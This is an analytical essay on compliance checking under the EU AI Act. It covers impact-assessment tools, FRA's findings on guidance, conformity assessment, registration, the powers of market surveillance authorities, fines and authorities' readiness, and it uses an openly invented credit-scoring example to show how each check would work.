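Researchers have tested some simpler tools. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) describes a report template developed with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. The researchers completed it for a real AI system at a large technology company, then had eight practitioners and five compliance experts evaluate the report against a generic format.

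This design can show whether the report is useful to its readers, but not whether a busy team would write a good one, because the researchers collected the practitioners' answers, had compliance experts review them, and then filled in the template themselves. A company that adopts the template will need someone to do that editing.

*ExploreGen* (2024) addresses an earlier step, identifying a technology's possible uses and their risks. It uses a language model to suggest uses and classify how risky each one is. In nine user studies on facial recognition, 12 developers and 13 compliance experts judged the suggestions. Many of the suggested uses were unfamiliar to them, especially those overlooked in the research literature.

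Language models could help with predicting misuse, which a participant in the TechOps trial found hard. They have improved greatly since 2024 and could now probably suggest many more plausible uses. But a team with 90 minutes needs a short list, so someone has to decide which suggestions deserve attention. A model could also miss a harm that nobody has written about, such as one caused by a local benefits office closing its complaints desk every August.

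Companies can use other tools to find out which rules apply to them. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 of these automated checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) and found large differences in quality. They consider the current tools suitable only for early orientation and warn of a "false sense of compliance".

Chatbots are more flexible, but a fluent answer can be just as misleading. Kővári, Ghafourian and colleagues (2025) built one, described in *Let's have a Chat with the EU AI Act*, that finds relevant passages and uses them to write its answers. They planned to compare these with answers from legal experts, but published the design before doing so. Newer models should handle the law better, but they still cannot determine from the text of the Act whether a bank's loan officers read the cases they review.

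All these tools also depend on developers choosing to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about developers who see no reason to, and tries to engage them with memorable stories of harm. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) Such developers rarely volunteer for studies of ethics tools, so results from willing participants probably overstate how useful the tools would be in an average team.

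### Would more guidance solve the problem?

To improve the poor assessments, FRA mainly recommends better guidance, tailored to each area and with practical examples. Many of its interviewees wanted this too. An employee of an asylum authority asked for a checklist to catch risks they might overlook, and a deployer in education said it had to "invent" its own guidelines. In the tests by Schnitzer and colleagues, users opened definitions and examples more than any other help.

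Guidance could easily fill some of the gaps that FRA found. A school that receives a form listing the right to education will at least have to consider it. FRA also offers a basic procedure in four steps:

1. Describe the system and its purpose.
2. Identify the people it is likely to affect.
3. Assess and reduce the effect on each relevant right, always including privacy, non-discrimination and access to a remedy.
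4. Decide whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Article 27 does not require the fourth step.

Some organisations already have more guidance than they can use. An interviewee in public benefits said they were "somewhat drowning in all the well-meaning guidelines". The Dutch government has a detailed assessment method, but FRA cites a pilot in which some public bodies lacked the expertise to carry it out. Interviewees in law enforcement, where providers and deployers saw the fewest risks, doubted that they needed an assessment, and another handbook is unlikely to persuade them.

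Lack of authority is a separate problem. A deployer in employment told FRA that it had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. The staff could evidently measure bias, so they needed someone who could order a change, not more guidance on measuring. A provider said that customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

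FRA's conversations with 18 members of the public, six each on education, recruitment and policing, best show the value of contact with affected people. Several people in the policing group worried that software for detecting false complaints could be biased. One wondered how anyone could complain about a system they did not know existed. The only provider FRA interviewed in law enforcement had seen no particular risks. Although the groups were far too small to represent the public, and inviting them to discuss the subject made concerns more likely to come up, they raised problems that a professional developer had missed.

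Guidance therefore seems most useful before a team has found a risk, when it may not know which rights to consider or what a legal term means. After that, time and authority seem to matter more. The AI Office could test this by asking the deployers that try out its draft FRIA template how many hours they spent, whom they consulted, who had the power to stop the system, and what they changed as a result. Rewriting the template's questions will not help if deployers already answer them all well but change nothing.

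## Checking compliance with the AI Act

Whether anyone notices that an assessment is missing, wrong or has no effect depends on who is allowed to see the documents, and when. The invented credit score passes most of the points where someone could check. The rules below follow the law as amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended law with the changes marked.

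| Checkpoint | Who sees what | What the public does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own conformity assessment | Only the company | The assessment and the technical file |
| Outside assessment (not for credit scores) | The outside body: technical file, data, sometimes the model | Its reasoning; the database shows only the certificate |
| EU database | Everyone: purpose, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Hazard log, test reports |
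| Bank's notification | Market surveillance authority: the completed template | The whole fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) |
| Authority's request | Market surveillance authority: technical file, data, source code as a last resort | Trade secrets and other confidential material |
| Rights body's request | For example, an equality body: documents, through the authority | The same |
| Incident report | The authority, the Commission and, for breaches of rights, the rights bodies | The report |
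| Request for an explanation | Refused applicant: the score's role and the main elements of the decision | Everything else in the file |

### The company's own assessment

Credit scoring is one of the listed uses for which the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VI, the software company has to:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examine the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements;
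3. verify that the design process and the monitoring after launch match that documentation.

Annex VI does not require a separate report or an examiner independent of the development team. The engineer who wrote hazard log entry H-07 could also check it.

The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, in digital form for software. It takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. The declaration names the signatory and any standards used, and states that the system complies with the AI Act and data protection law, but it doesn't include test results.

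A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications. A company that expects to update its model every quarter should therefore describe the updates and their limits from the start. An authority should read that description closely, because a vague description could cover almost any change.

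### Outside assessment

When the law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, that assessor has much more to do. Under Annex VII, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the data where relevant. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If other checks are not enough to establish compliance, it can examine the trained model. It also carries out periodic audits, and its certificate for a listed use lasts at most four years. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying.

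Each notified body must tell the others which approvals it has refused, so a provider can't hide a refusal from the next body it applies to. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so it both approves the system and supervises it.

For regulated products such as medical devices, the assessor that already checks the product can also check the AI. Existing assessors must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

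### Registration and notification

Before selling the credit score, the company registers it in the EU database. The entry briefly describes the system's inputs and logic, lists the countries where it is available, and includes the declaration and the instructions for use. Anyone can therefore read the company's warning to the bank, including the error rates for each group.

A bank does not have to register its use of a credit-scoring system, because that duty applies only to deployers that are public authorities or act for one. A refused applicant can therefore find the system in the EU database but not which banks use it. A city council that uses a hiring tool must register that use and include summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and its data protection impact assessment.

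The public now learns less about systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. After amendments by the European Parliament and Council, entries for these systems no longer include a short summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the member states where the system is available. They must still name the legal condition on which the provider relies. A reader might see that a provider considers its CV tool to perform a "narrow procedural task" but not why, and a Portuguese job seeker could not tell from the entry whether the tool is available in Portugal.

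EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) objects that regulators, researchers and affected people will find it harder to assess whether providers classify their systems correctly. The objection is stronger for researchers and affected people than for regulators, who can still request the provider's written assessment. The Commission had wanted to abolish these entries altogether, and EDRi welcomes the decision to keep them.

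The bank sends its completed FRIA template to its financial supervisor, which is normally the market surveillance authority for lending. The supervisor does not have to reply.

### What authorities can demand

A market surveillance authority can obtain the company's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, by remote access if necessary. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. If the system depends on somebody else's general-purpose model and the authority cannot get the information it needs, the AI Office must respond within 30 days with whatever information the Office considers relevant.

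What happens next depends on what the authority finds:

- If a formal item is missing, such as the technical documentation, the declaration or the registration, it sets a deadline for putting this right. Article 83 lists these items, and a FRIA is not among them.
- If the system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the company has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it.
- If a provider wrongly classified its system as not high-risk, it must bring the system into compliance. It faces a fine if it did so to avoid the requirements.
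- If the system complies but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 allows the authority to require changes anyway.

Article 82 matters when a provider sets its own limits. Even if the invented company followed every standard in choosing its 3-point limit, the authority could conclude that the remaining gap puts applicants' rights at risk. It would first have to consult the national body that protects the right concerned, and the Commission would then review any measure the authority took.

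That body, for instance an equality body, can also ask for documents itself. Under the 2024 text, it could request them directly and had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the amendment, requests under Article 77 go through the authority, which must obtain the documents from the company or the bank where necessary. The body no longer has to work out who holds which file, but an understaffed authority could delay the body's investigation. The body keeps any direct powers it has under other laws. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone broke the law, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

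The AI Office takes over from the national authorities when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot developer whose hiring tool runs on its own model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and systems provided by banks. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company.

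### Incidents, complaints and fines

A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of fundamental rights law are probably the hardest incidents to recognise. When the invented bank measures a gap of 4.1 points, the company has to decide whether this might be unlawful discrimination, a question a court could take years to settle. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a cautious company would send one.

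Before they tell the authority, engineers also may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The invented company should save the version of the model that produced the gap before it starts a repair.

Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority, which must take complaints into account. A refused applicant can also ask the bank to explain the score's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Neither right gives the applicant access to the technical file. An employee who knows that an entry in the file is false has better evidence, and the EU's whistleblower rules cover reports of such breaches.

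The maximum fines, as summarised in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, are:

| Breach | Amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million | 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The amendment extended the lower figure to small mid-caps. If the software company is a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, breaching a provider's duties could cost it up to €600,000. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €300 million for breaching its general duties as a deployer.

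The €15 million or 3% ceiling applies to the duties listed in Article 99(4), which do not include the FRIA required by Article 27. The 2026 amendment added some duties on sharing information with other providers, but not the FRIA. Each member state therefore sets its own penalty for a missing FRIA, and a bank that skips one may pay very little.

### A catalogue of 66 checks

An inspector who receives the company's file still has to decide what to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, written by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden in December 2025, turns the Act into a catalogue of requirements and checks. It starts with the seven requirements of the 2019 ethics guidelines and adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divide these 11 requirements into 48 narrower ones and attach 66 checks drawn from standards,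 an audit manual, the GDPR and research papers.

Each check has a type and at least one target. A "control" looks for a procedure, document or safeguard, while a "test" examines how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Here are four of the checks, applied to the credit score:

| Check | Type | Target | What the inspector looks for |
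|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage tracking | Control | Data, processes | A record of how the company cleaned and combined old loan data |
| Fairness metrics | Test | Data, model, processes | Refusal rates by group in test report T-31 |
| Model calibration | Test | Model | Whether about 10% of applicants with a predicted risk of 10% default |
| Manual override | Control | Processes, final product | A way for the loan officer to overrule the score |

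The two labels make it easy to see what an inspection has left out. If an inspector has ticked only controls on processes, nobody has yet examined the model.

The catalogue is also unbalanced, since 53 of the 66 checks are controls and only 13 are tests. All seven checks on human oversight are controls. A bank whose officers confirm 99% of the refusals they review could pass all seven, as long as the officers can intervene and the software logs what they do. None of the seven would test the officers on cases with known errors.

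### Societal and environmental well-being in the catalogue

Societal and environmental well-being gets three checks. Only one has a clear basis in what the Act requires of a credit-scoring company:

| Check | Type and target | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks its energy use and carbon footprint | Test; processes, final product | A description of computing resources in the technical file, but no energy or carbon figure |
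| The design aligns with fundamental rights | Control; processes | Management of risks to rights under Article 9; a FRIA from certain deployers |
| The organisation has an independent ethics committee or officer | Control; processes | Nothing |

The catalogue cites Articles 27 and 40 as requiring systems to be "aligned with broader ethical and sustainability goals". Neither article requires this, because Article 27 covers only fundamental rights and the standards under Article 40 are voluntary. The ethics committee comes from a non-binding UNESCO recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that their 11 requirements add nothing to the content of the law.

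Energy tracking is still a sensible check, and it takes little effort for a small model. But as worded, the check only covers whether anyone monitors consumption, so a system that wastes energy would pass as long as someone measured it. The check on rights does require a judgement about the system, but it gives no criterion. One inspector might reject any model that uses postcodes, while another might accept it because the company had written a page about discrimination. An inspector can easily confirm that an ethics committee exists, but would have to read its minutes to see whether the committee has ever changed or stopped a product.

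Some of the other checks also go beyond the Act, such as letting affected communities take part in design and giving outside auditors a secure portal. A company may have good reasons to do both, but an authority could not fine it for refusing. The catalogue would be safer to use if each check had a third label, "required" or "voluntary".

It also omits two things the law requires. None of the nine checks on risk management covers whether the residual risk is acceptable, although the accompanying text mentions that duty. None of the 66 checks covers whether the deployer has completed a FRIA, so an inspector could work through them all without noticing that the bank had not written one.

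The researchers applied the catalogue to software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. They filled in entries for 10 of the 11 requirements, leaving out societal and environmental well-being. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with simulated attacks, but others are instructions, such as "provide a datasheet". The case therefore shows how to fill in the catalogue more than whether the catalogue finds faults.

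The entry on participation shows how easily a check can lose its purpose. One question in the catalogue is whether affected users and communities were involved, and the answer given is that security experts and engineers reviewed the design, with no mention of drivers. The case also applies the Act's requirements directly, although for vehicles they will mostly apply through separate vehicle legislation.

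### Existence, accuracy and effect

An inspector can ask three different things about an impact document: whether it exists, whether it is accurate, and whether the assessment reduced harm. For the credit score, they require different kinds of evidence:

| Question | Example | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Test report T-31 has a date and a signature; the supervisor has received the bank's FRIA | By looking |
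| Are its figures accurate? | Version C refused 180 of 1,900 minority borrowers who had repaid | By measurement |
| Are its assessments sound? | The company called the harm "serious" and the remaining gap "acceptable" | By judgement |
| Did the assessment reduce harm? | Fewer minority applicants who would repay are refused a loan | Only after deployment |

Checking whether a document exists takes minutes, and in New York outside researchers could do little else. Whoever checks still needs to know which organisations had to write one. A bank supervisor can compare the FRIAs it has received with its list of supervised banks, but it also has to ask the banks that sent none whether they use AI to score applicants.

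To check the figures, an authority would ideally run version C on the same borrowers again. But Article 4a requires the company to delete the survey replies when version C passes, after which nobody can repeat the ethnic bias test on the same people. This rule protects the borrowers but makes the most important number in the file the hardest to verify. The company should at least keep the model, the test program and the totals for each group, so that an authority can check the arithmetic and run the test on a new sample.

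An inspector can check whether the company set its limit before the test, whether it considered what happens to people who are refused, and whether its reasons for accepting a gap of 1 point would convince someone outside the company. No measurement can establish that the gap is acceptable, and two competent inspectors may disagree, so they should write down their own reasons too.

The effect on applicants is the hardest to establish. The bank expects 9,500 minority applicants a year who would repay. At the rates in the test, version A would refuse 1,710 of them and version C about 900, so the change should prevent about 800 wrongful refusals a year. The bank cannot confirm this prediction directly, because refused applicants leave no repayment records.

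The company can partly solve this by keeping version A running in the background, with no influence on decisions. The bank can later count how many applicants repaid loans that version C approved but version A would have refused. If the number is close to 800, the prediction was right. This method cannot detect applicants whom both versions wrongly refuse.

Someone also has to judge whether the assessment led the company to drop the postcode, since the company might have done so for another reason. If the change log shows that version A was ready for release until it failed the bias test, the assessment was very probably the reason.

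### How ready the authorities are

Checking compliance depends on national authorities, which many member states were slow to appoint. Member states had to publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights by 2 November 2024 and contact details for their authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in appointing authorities and in setting up the national conformity assessment systems that notified bodies depend on. The recitals don't list the late countries or give their number. The amendment gave companies more time but set no new deadline for member states to designate authorities.

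An authority may be formally designated and still have nobody who can test a model. Article 70 requires enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. Few authorities are likely to have all of this expertise. For example, a financial supervisor has probably examined credit models for years, but mainly to see whether the bank will lose money. An equality body understands discrimination but may never have worked with a dataset.

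Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff. The first reports were due in August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027, four months before the duties for listed uses begin. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them, so the public may not learn how many inspectors a country has.

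Suppose an authority has five specialists, each of whom needs three weeks to check one system thoroughly and works 45 weeks a year. Together they can check 75 systems a year. If the country has 1,500 high-risk systems, checking each of them once would take 20 years.

Authorities can call on a panel of independent scientists for help, though they may have to pay a fee, and the Commission must designate centres to support them with testing. The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but only within the EU's normal budget procedure, so the office can receive less than it needs.

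### For and against self-assessment

With so few inspectors, most providers will be the only ones to assess their systems before launch. There are good reasons for this. A start-up with twelve employees can afford to examine its own file, whereas an outside assessment would add fees and weeks of waiting, possibly again after each substantial modification. Manufacturers of many ordinary products already sign their own declarations under the same CE system. The legislators explain in recital 125 that they limited outside assessment, at least for the initial phase, because product certifiers have experience with a different kind of risk. The development team also knows its system better than an outside assessor could.

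The main objection is that the company assesses its own compliance. The invented company set the limit, ran the test, judged the result acceptable and signed the declaration, while wanting to sell the product. EDRi makes a similar point about providers deciding whether their systems are high-risk. It argues that without the public register, companies could have avoided key duties "with almost no public trace".

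The comparison with product safety is also imperfect because parents notice a broken toy and complain, while a person refused a loan cannot tell that the refusal is part of a pattern. Self-assessment of credit scores therefore needs more inspections afterwards to work as well as it does for toys.

Outside assessment would only reduce the conflict of interest, since a provider can normally choose its notified body and pays it. The assessor would also have no official figure for an acceptable gap. But someone outside the company would at least read its reasons before any applicant is refused.

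The Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses, including credit scoring, without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Authorities would have to examine a random sample of files each year and repeat some of the tests to find out how well self-assessment works.
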